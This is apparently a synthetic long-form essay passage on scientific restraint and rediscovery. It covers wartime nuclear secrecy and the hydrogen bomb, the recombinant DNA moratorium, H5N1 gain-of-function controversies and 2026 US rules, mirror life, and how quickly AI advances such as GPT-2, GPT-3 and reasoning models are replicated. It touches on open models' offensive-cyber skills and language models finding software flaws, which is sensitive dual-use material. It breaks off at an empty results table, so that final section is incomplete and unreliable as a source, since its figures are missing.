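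Park and colleagues make a strong case that graphite was impractical for Germany by 1942. It is less clear what German physicists would have done with Fermi's figure in 1940. Two of Joliot-Curie's collaborators, who had fled to England, also overestimated how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, but others could check their work against Fermi's. Fermi's figure would have given Bothe a reason to suspect his sample. He would still have needed purer material, and Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940.

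Secrecy probably deprived the Germans of a useful clue, but shortages and low priority held them back more. *New report* (2015), from the AI safety institute MIRI, gives a similar summary of a study of Szilard: his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because it was far behind for other reasons. The Allies used whatever time they gained to build the weapon first.

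### What Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one. Although the American physicists had hidden their results, their silence showed how seriously they took the subject, which gave Flerov weak evidence that a bomb could be built. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but evidently too few to hide the gap. To do that, some physicists would have had to keep publishing ordinary work in the field while others worked in secret.

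The letter may not have been decisive. As a reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out in 1995, Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British committee's report that a bomb was feasible. According to the historian David Holloway, the report reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it at first, partly because the security chief Lavrentiy Beria suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 (*David Holloway's Interview*, Nuclear Museum, 2018).

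Soviet physicists already had the main ideas. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had published on chain reactions, and by 1941 they had estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had hesitated to publish. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper for the secret memorandum that led to the British report. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, two physicists in Kharkov described a bomb without knowing of the secret Western work. One of them made a last appeal for military research on atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941). But Soviet officials gave the work little attention, and the country was still short of uranium in August 1945.

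Hiroshima was much stronger evidence that an atomic bomb was possible. Stalin turned a laboratory-sized project into a crash programme that involved more than 600,000 people by 1951. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, using a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for it at the Los Alamos laboratory. Holloway believes Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without espionage, but more slowly.

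### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet test led American officials to consider a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb sets off a much larger explosion by fusing light nuclei. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build one. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it on 30 October. All eight members present hoped that nations could avoid developing the weapon. The same report recommended more atomic weapons for tactical use and criticised the country's production of fissionable material as too small, so the committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

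The members differed over what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to make the hydrogen bomb, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the existing American stock of atomic bombs would suffice for retaliation. They also wanted to avoid demonstrating that the weapon was feasible.

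Fermi, who had dismissed Szilard's request for secrecy ten years earlier, wrote a separate opinion with Isidor Rabi. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would be useful even without inspections, because the United States could very likely detect another country's preparations once they reached the stage of a test.

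The committee gave the United States a better than even chance of making the weapon within five years, and thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have one within ten. Both countries were faster. American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb in three years, and Soviet scientists exploded their first, less advanced one in August 1953. The committee had judged an early design that did not work, and could not have foreseen the idea that replaced it.

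On 31 January 1950, President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of the weapon had argued that the Soviet Union might be in the lead, although the government had no information about a Soviet hydrogen bomb project. In the spring of 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the principle of a staged weapon, in which one nuclear explosion sets off a second, separate one. The Americans scheduled a test for 1 November 1952.

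In 1952 some of the same people tried again to hold the work back. A panel of State Department advisers chaired by Oppenheimer proposed postponing the first hydrogen bomb test, scheduled for three days before a presidential election, because they thought the next president should decide. One member, Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the war, also wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test such weapons. Each country could detect the other's explosions, so any violation would quickly become known. The government rejected the postponement and tested on schedule. The United States would probably have kept its lead after a delay of months, since Soviet scientists had still not found the staged principle, though nobody in Washington knew that.

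### How independent the five programmes were

Five countries had tested a staged weapon by the end of 1968.

| Country | First fission test | First full staged test | Time between them | Years after the American staged test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5.0 |
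| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | 14.6 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15.8 |

The dates depend slightly on which tests count. Britain tested staged designs with disappointing yields in May 1957, and China tested the principle on a smaller scale in December 1966.

The later makers of the hydrogen bomb all knew that it was possible, though a list of multiples might count it as a discovery with five makers. The Soviet case is the best documented. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) draws on the research of German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons scientist with access to the presidential archive. Intelligence about early American work first interested the Soviet Union in the weapon. However, the design that Fuchs reported did not work, and Soviet scientists struggled with it until early 1954. The bomb they tested in 1953 was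 their own design. Goncharov's evidence is that they learned nothing of interest from the fallout of the 1952 American test, although some American writers had suspected that it taught them the staged principle.

Soviet physicists found the Teller-Ulam principle themselves in the first months of 1954, three years after Teller and Ulam and less than a year and a half after the American test. Fuchs had passed one of the ideas behind it to the Soviets, but in the late 1940s nobody on either side understood its importance. This is fairly good evidence of independent discovery by people who knew that some solution existed.

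In May 1952 the American physicist Hans Bethe told the Atomic Energy Commission that Fuchs's information would lead Soviet scientists to the same failure as the Americans. Teller replied that modifying the early ideas could well lead to a similar discovery, and that the Soviet Union might be far ahead. The stolen design was unworkable, as Bethe said, but Soviet scientists were able to move beyond it, as Teller had warned, although they were not ahead of the Americans.

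The other three programmes had more help. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war and could study the fallout of American and Soviet tests before their own succeeded. Chinese accounts describe an independent design, made after Soviet advisers had left. According to French accounts, a British official confirmed in 1967 that one of the ideas French scientists were considering was correct. Knowing that a weapon is possible does not help much if a government gives the work little priority. France had known throughout its nuclear programme that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but still took more than three times as long as China to get from a fission bomb to a staged one.

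### Whether American restraint would have slowed the Soviet Union

Holloway's account gives some support to the 1949 advisers. Fuchs's information, Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 all made the Soviet effort more urgent. Only two countries were then working seriously on the weapon, so if the United States had abstained, it would have removed much of the world's effort and probably slowed the rest.

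However, Soviet scientists had begun work on the hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, and the design they tested in 1953 did not depend on American success. Andrei Sakharov, who conceived that design, later wrote that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to exploit it. Stalin had similarly suspected that the American proposal for international control of atomic energy was a way to keep the American monopoly.

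Sakharov's claim that the Soviet Union would not have stopped is hard to dispute, but it does not settle whether the Soviet Union would have taken longer or whether waiting would have endangered the United States. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in a 1976 book that waiting would not have done so. He thought the United States had so many atomic bombs that it could have waited until the Soviet test of 1953 and still built a staged weapon before the Soviet Union had enough of its own to affect the military balance.

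The Soviet test of 1953 would therefore probably have happened even if the Americans had shown restraint, though perhaps somewhat later. The effect of restraint on the Soviet staged weapon is less certain. Soviet scientists turned to staging after giving up on the old design, when they knew that the Americans had succeeded with something. Without that knowledge they might have needed a few more years, or they might have found it at about the same time because they had run out of alternatives.

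Delaying the hydrogen bomb by a few years might have been useful, because Stalin died in March 1953 and his successors were more willing to negotiate. The test ban that Vannevar Bush had wanted was partly achieved in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. By then all three had staged hydrogen bombs. China and France did not sign, and they tested theirs in the atmosphere in 1967 and 1968.

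## Restraint in biology, from recombinant DNA to mirror life

Biologists have also held back from work they thought dangerous, but they argued in public and stopped some of their experiments, whereas the nuclear physicists had mostly kept working and hidden their results. Biologists did this with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, when several laboratories could already do the experiments, and with influenza after 2011, when two laboratories had already done the experiments in dispute. Since 2024 a group of scientists has been trying to prevent the creation of mirror life, which nobody yet knows how to make.

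### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He described the project that summer at a school in Sicily, where about eighty people sat up until midnight discussing the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, feared that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the joined DNA into bacteria, but he could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he agreed to wait.

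Berg's restraint did not delay the field. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put recombinant DNA into *E. coli*, where it copied itself and made the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. They used no tumour genes, so nobody had yet taken the step Berg gave up. But within about two years of his decision, others had developed a general technique that many laboratories could have used to take it.

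Some of the scientists who heard about this work asked the National Academy of Sciences to act, and the academy turned to Berg. In April 1974 he gathered a small group that included James Watson, and in July the group published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have, and the other would link genes from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For other animal DNA, the group asked only that such work "not be undertaken lightly". Boyer and Cohen, the people best placed to go ahead, also promised to stop. They were not on the committee but decided to sign the letter, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

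Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, yet scientists observed it universally, according to the National Library of Medicine. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared it to the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939, which Joliot-Curie had declined to join because he distrusted his rivals and did not want to lose the credit. Biologists in 1974 had less reason to worry about either, because a rival who broke the moratorium could get credit only by publishing, which would reveal the violation. They also gave up little, since everyone expected the work to resume after a conference.

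That conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had little data on the risks. Watson, who had signed the letter, by then opposed restrictions, but most participants agreed that research should resume under strict rules. The moratorium had lasted seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, did not issue detailed guidelines until July 1976.

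The guidelines matched the precautions to the risk of each type of experiment. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on leaving. They also set levels of biological containment, based on how well the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. At the middle level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive there. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent more than a year developing a strain weak enough to qualify. Biologists thus used part of the time to make the work safer, as well as to decide whether to continue.

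The guidelines could be revised, and NIH relaxed them within a few years as experience showed that the dangers were small. The moratorium is therefore weak evidence about whether scientists can give up truly dangerous research that they want to do. It is better evidence about what scientists lose by pausing briefly. Berg later thought that the early caution had helped the field succeed by reassuring the public. Others saw a needless controversy. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as reluctant to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out.

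The rules may have changed who won races more than when the results arrived. In 1978 several teams were trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to use natural human DNA, for which the rules required the highest level of containment, so it ran the experiment at a British military laboratory at Porton Down, where it failed. The new company Genentech and its partners used genes built from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover, and announced their success that September. This is an example of replaceability, since the rules held back one team but another still got the result.

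*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between governments that came into force a month later. The treaty had far more formal authority, but it provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Scientists had little to gain from breaching the moratorium because they needed credit for their work, but a weapons programme doesn't need to publish anything.

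### Influenza that spreads through the air

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The two groups reached similar results by different methods, making this a case of multiple discovery in hazardous research. NIH funded both groups, and many flu researchers were asking whether the virus could start a pandemic, so the overlap was not pure coincidence. If either group had abstained, the world would have learned the answer from the other within months. In 2013 a group in Harbin, China, published related work on hybrid flu viruses.

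Fouchier described his result at a conference in September 2011, so other scientists already knew it could be done by the time American officials were considering the two manuscripts. In December a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work, and that only people with a good reason receive those details. But there was no system for choosing those people or sending them the details. Breit's committee had managed this for fission papers in 1940, helped by a war and a much smaller community. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

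Researchers and governments also stopped the experiments themselves, several times.

| What stopped | Who decided | Period | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the two papers in full | The journals, after the board's advice | December 2011 to May and June 2012 | Full publication |
| Experiments on H5N1 that spreads between mammals | 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka | January 2012 to January 2013 | Special US review before funding |
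| US funding for making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The White House | October 2014 to December 2017 | Case-by-case review by a federal panel |
| US funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research | A presidential order | From May 2025 | A ban on federal funding, July 2026 |

The researchers announced a pause of 60 days and then extended it to a year. They wanted time to explain the value of the work, and governments and the World Health Organization used the pause to discuss safety standards. The funding pause of 2014 followed accidents in federal laboratories, where staff had mishandled anthrax and flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped about twenty NIH projects, though officials later let about half of them continue. The government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits and wrote a new review procedure, under which it had approved work by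 both Fouchier and Kawaoka by early 2019.

The pauses delayed the work and produced new procedures, but they did not settle whether the experiments were worth doing. Supporters argued that the 2011 results proved H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which some experts had doubted. They said this strengthened the case for vaccines and gave people who monitor wild viruses some idea of what to look for. Critics replied that monitoring was too patchy and slow to make much use of the information, and that safer experiments could teach similar lessons. They also feared that an accident or deliberate misuse of the published methods could start a pandemic.

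Estimates of the accident risk differed widely. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that one laboratory doing such work for a year would cause a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Fouchier, accounting for the precautions in his own laboratory, estimated less than one pandemic in billions of years. Much of the difference comes from whether one assumes that layers of protection fail independently. If a careless institution is likely to neglect them all at once, one can't multiply their small failure rates together, and the risk is much higher than Fouchier's figure.

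Replaceability affects the risks of misuse and accidents differently. If two laboratories publish similar methods, the second adds little to what a malicious reader could learn. But an accident can happen in either laboratory, so the second adds about as much accident risk as the first. A virologist who expects a rival to do the experiment anyway still lowers the risk of an accident by not doing it. The second experiment also adds little benefit, since showing that H5N1 can adapt to mammals is valuable mainly the first time.

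### The American rules in 2026

The executive order of 5 May 2025 was broader than the earlier pauses. NIH ended its support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign groups in countries that the government distrusted or where it considered oversight inadequate, and suspended support for all other such research until a new policy took effect. The order set a deadline of 120 days for replacement rules, but they took more than fourteen months.

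On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) barred federal agencies from funding research that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or infect new hosts, if the result could do serious harm to society. An independent panel must review projects that might fall into this category, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy replaces the 2024 rules, which combined policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017 and relied partly on lists of particular pathogens. The new rules rely on a judgement of risk instead.

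In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist and long-standing critic of such research, welcomed the ban and noted that it covers experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. He also approved of leaving borderline cases to reviewers, because no list could cover everything biologists might do. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are so broad that the ban will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds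 shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Neither side yet knows how strict the rules will be in practice. In mid-November 2026 scientists were still waiting for NIH's instructions, and the projects it had identified as possible dangerous gain-of-function research remained on hold, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes. The suspension had by then lasted a year and a half. NIH was also considering replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending oversight to all biohazards and reducing the paperwork for low-risk research.

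Nearly all the American limits are conditions on federal funding. They reach widely, because universities that depend on federal grants can't easily ignore them, and NIH had funded Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands as well as Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. But privately funded work is outside the ban, and the government acknowledges that stopping it would require new laws. The states and philanthropists who stepped in when President Bush limited stem cell funding would probably be less eager to pay for dangerous flu experiments, which need expensive laboratories and have less popular support. A rich company or a foreign government could still pay for them.

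Repeated suspensions may also have effects that outlast them. A young virologist who has seen funding stop in 2014 and again in 2025 has good reason to choose another subject. Gross found something similar among firms whose wartime patents the government kept secret. If this happens in virology, it would lower the rediscovery rate for hazardous flu results, but it would also leave fewer experts to respond to an outbreak, which is the danger that worries the microbiologists.

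### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. Chemists can make some reversed molecules, which are useful for drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror organism would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Ordinary life could not evolve into one by small steps, so a mirror organism could exist only if someone built it.

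In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. The 38 scientists included Nobel laureates and people who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first been sceptical of the danger. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. Mirror bacteria might therefore escape them all and spread through people, animals, plants and the environment. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

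"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended that governments not permit research aimed at making mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. It also recommended preventing anyone from making a complete set of the components for a mirror cell. It proposed no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine or other research, and supported continuing most work on ordinary synthetic cells. It argued that mirror bacteria would have few benefits, since chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. Scientists who give up the project therefore lose much less than physicists would have lost by giving up fission.

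Nobody is close to making a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was probably at least a decade away, and two of them, writing in Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image biological systems, supported a cautious approach in Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*, but doubted that anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. If he is right, strict rules now might hinder useful chemistry to guard against a distant danger. Zhu has a professional interest in the question, but so did the researchers who gave up a goal of their own.

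Other scientists question how dangerous such an organism would be. Mirror bacteria would find less food, because many nutrients come in only a left- or right-handed form. British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report. Adamala and colleagues reply that some bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and that a bacterium might not need specialised means of infection if the body's defences failed to stop its growth. Both sides are reasoning from how separate molecules and ordinary bacteria behave.

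This uncertainty will be harder to reduce than it was for recombinant DNA. In the 1970s biologists did the experiments in containment, learned that the risks were small, and relaxed the rules. The most direct test of mirror life would be to build the organism, which Adamala and colleagues want to prevent. They think even a weakened version would be unsafe, since others could remove its safeguards fairly easily. They suggest instead studying how mirror molecules interact with immune systems, which would provide useful but indirect evidence.

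Scientists discussed the problem at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. Official bodies have mostly issued warnings so far. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers cautioned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could be catastrophic in some scenarios, according to kz24.news, and the World Health Organization put the capability at least about a decade away. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life. The most concrete step is the American policy of the same month, which lists mirror organisms among the research that federal agencies may not fund. It does not cover private money or other countries.

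Agreeing this early helps because no laboratory has a nearly finished organism to abandon and no country needs to catch up with another. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* adds that governments can develop safeguards alongside the science, which is easier than imposing them afterwards. The warning does not prove that a mirror organism can be made, since nobody has made one, but it draws attention to the idea, including from people who might want to cause harm. Adamala and colleagues accepted this risk because they needed other scientists to check the argument and governments to act on it.

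Early agreement is also easier to reach than to keep. The scientists who have agreed to abstain could not make a mirror bacterium this year anyway, so their compliance is weak evidence of what will happen when the tools exist. Those tools will probably improve even if nobody wants a mirror bacterium, because work on mirror drugs and synthetic cells continues. Adamala and colleagues therefore want governments to review the limits regularly and ensure that anyone trying to make one would still face several difficult and expensive steps.

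Once the general technology is available, those obstacles would have to keep the yearly chance of success very low to prevent anyone from building a mirror bacterium. Even if the chance were only 1 in 50 each year, someone would more likely than not build one within 50 years. A seven-month pause was enough for recombinant DNA because scientists could use it to make the experiments safer. Adamala and colleagues doubt that any defence could protect whole ecosystems from mirror bacteria, so restraint here would have to last until someone finds such a defence or shows that the danger is small.

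## How quickly AI advances are repeated, and discoveries made by AI

AI developers have several times held back systems they had built, because they feared misuse or wanted to keep a lead. Their rivals usually announced when they had built an equivalent, so it is easier to measure how long the secrecy lasted than in most fields. It has lasted from about four months to two years. But most of the rivals knew what the first developer had achieved, and often much about how it was done, so these intervals show how fast an advance spreads. Independent discovery could take much longer.

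### GPT-2

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then write text. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. The company had trained four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It released the smallest version first and the others in stages, which delayed the full model by nine months.

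OpenAI used the time to have four outside institutions study how to detect the model's output, how readers responded to it, and how extremists might use it. It also watched online forums where people were likely to plan misuse. It found discussion of misuse but almost no sign that anyone was building anything, and most of the people discussing it lacked the skill to do so. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted the discussion.

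Students at two universities had meanwhile reproduced the largest GPT-2 model. At Brown University, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had done it with about $50,000 of cloud computing, supplied by Google. They started from the code of Grover, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and kept most of its settings. Grover's developers had also released their model cautiously, in steps, but their code still made the students' work much easier. The Brown group published its model before OpenAI released its largest version, partly to show that withholding it was futile.

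Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish his replication too, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. In *Addendum* he explained that even an imperfect copy might save someone part of the computing needed for a better one. His restraint did little to keep such a model from the public, since the Brown students published theirs within months.

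OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on secrecy, because motivated people could repeat its results. It had already described the design of GPT-2 and shown that the model worked, so the students were copying a known result. Their copy therefore does not show how soon someone else would have built such a model if OpenAI had never announced GPT-2.

The cost barrier did not last either. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by June 2024 anyone could train a model of this class for about $20. The cost had been $50,000 just under five years earlier, so it halved about every five months. Willison was commenting on an essay by Jack Clark, who had taken part in the GPT-2 decision. Clark still thought that well-founded forecasts of harm from AI tend to come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when the harm will come and how severe it will be.

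### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier used nine case studies and interviews or emails with about 30 experts to trace how long others took to match it. The British company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, though it did not publish the details for another year. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, by a group at Meta, the owner of Facebook, came after 23 months.

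Computing power was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed and preliminary runs, and that Meta spent about $6 million on its replica, using better chips and more publicly available software. As far as he could tell, only companies with more than $10 million, or their partners, had built anything similar in the first two years. Details of the method mattered less, since he estimated that knowing all of a model's training settings saves someone copying it about 8 per cent of the computing.

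Google and DeepMind already had the computing power, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's view, they lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. GPT-3 provided that insight, and publicity about what it could do sped up others' work more than any other factor. OpenAI could have kept its method secret and still given its strongest rivals what they needed, which was proof of what was possible.

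Cottier also estimated how long others would have taken to find the same thing without OpenAI's papers, which is what matters for restraint. He put it at about six months, with a 90 per cent range of 1 to 18 months. If the chance of rediscovery was the same each month and the odds were even by six months, there was a 75 per cent chance that someone would have found it within a year. If the odds were even only by 18 months, that chance falls to 37 per cent, which is still far above the 2 to 3 per cent a year that Clancy used for an ordinary scientific idea. But the estimate is one researcher's judgement, and he described many of his figures as highly uncertain.

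Cottier did not think multiple discovery played much part in the spread of these models. That is consistent with the six months, since OpenAI published before anyone else reached the same result, and the later developers built on its work. Merton would have called GPT-3 a forestalled multiple. Cottier also suspected that OpenAI published earlier than it needed to so that it would be first. Even so, it had held the paper for about four months, and DeepMind held its paper on Gopher for about nine. Both companies seem to have done so partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, and Cottier thought both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly.

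### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat attempts that score well. It did not publish the method, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the same month. The following week the technology group Alibaba claimed to have an even better model, according to Shibu (2025), in *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*.

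In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its training method, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with an ordinary language model and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. DeepSeek scored each answer, subtracted the average score, and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If 4 of the 16 were right, scoring 1, and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer would then count +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training would make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

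DeepSeek gave this first version no human-written solutions to imitate, but its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and it began to check and revise its own reasoning. DeepSeek concluded that the essential requirements were hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough computing power. Several companies had all three by the end of 2024. After DeepSeek published the method, outsiders reproduced it on a small scale before the end of January.

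Whether R1 was an independent discovery is harder to settle. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had used its work, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same accusation (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can give it much of the other model's ability at a small fraction of the cost. *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (AP News, 2025) reports that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed specific evidence.

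DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model might have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some web pages in its training data contained many answers from those models. It said it had not included such text on purpose. Even if the accusation was right, distillation would explain R1's general knowledge better than its method, since OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning. DeepSeek had also published the scoring method described above in early 2024, before o1 appeared.

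OpenAI's announcement probably still helped, because every competitor learned from it that reinforcement learning on hard problems worked and was worth a great deal of computing. DeepSeek and Moonshot were in a similar position to the Soviet physicists who worked out the staged hydrogen bomb in 1954 knowing that the Americans had some solution. The two Chinese companies' results are a good example of a multiple, because the companies worked at the same time and published within days of each other, so neither can have waited for the other's results.

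### How far open models trail

Researchers now regularly measure how far other AI models lag behind the leading ones. They compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For each strong open model, they look for when the best closed model reached the same score.

The research group Epoch AI measures the lag of open models with an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it estimated that open models had trailed by four months on average since January, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests skills useful for attacking computer systems. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

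| What researchers compared | Period | Estimated lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | two models of 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The gap widened slightly in general ability but narrowed in AISI's cyber tests. Changes of a month or two may mean little, because the result depends on the tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, points out that evaluators use simple standard set-ups, while developers train their models to work inside more elaborate software. The average can also hide a larger gap on the hardest tasks. In a joint British and American evaluation reported by The Decoder, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the best open model so far on offensive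 cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, especially on the hardest ones.

These estimates probably understate how far behind the followers are, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. More importantly, the followers read the leaders' papers, see which products succeed, and can train on the leaders' outputs. If the leading companies all stopped, the open developers would reach the leaders' present level within months, but to go further they would have to find out for themselves what works, which would cost them as much as it costs the leaders. By comparison, Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost about an eighth as much as the original. A follower who is four months behind could therefore take much longer than four months to replace the leader.

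### When anyone can ask

AI also changes how likely people are to repeat discoveries in other fields. Some ideas are hard to find because few people know both of the subjects they combine. Language models are trained on the literature of both, so someone who thinks to ask can find such an idea without that rare expertise, given access to a model and enough computing power to question it repeatedly.

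A model can give different answers to the same question, so repeated attempts make a discovery more likely. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The chance of rediscovery accumulates over years in the same way.

The security researcher Sean Heelan published usable values of p in May 2025. He had found a flaw in the Linux operating system by hand, and gave the relevant code to several models 100 times each. The second and third columns below show his results, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

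| Model and task | Found the flaw | Missed it | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
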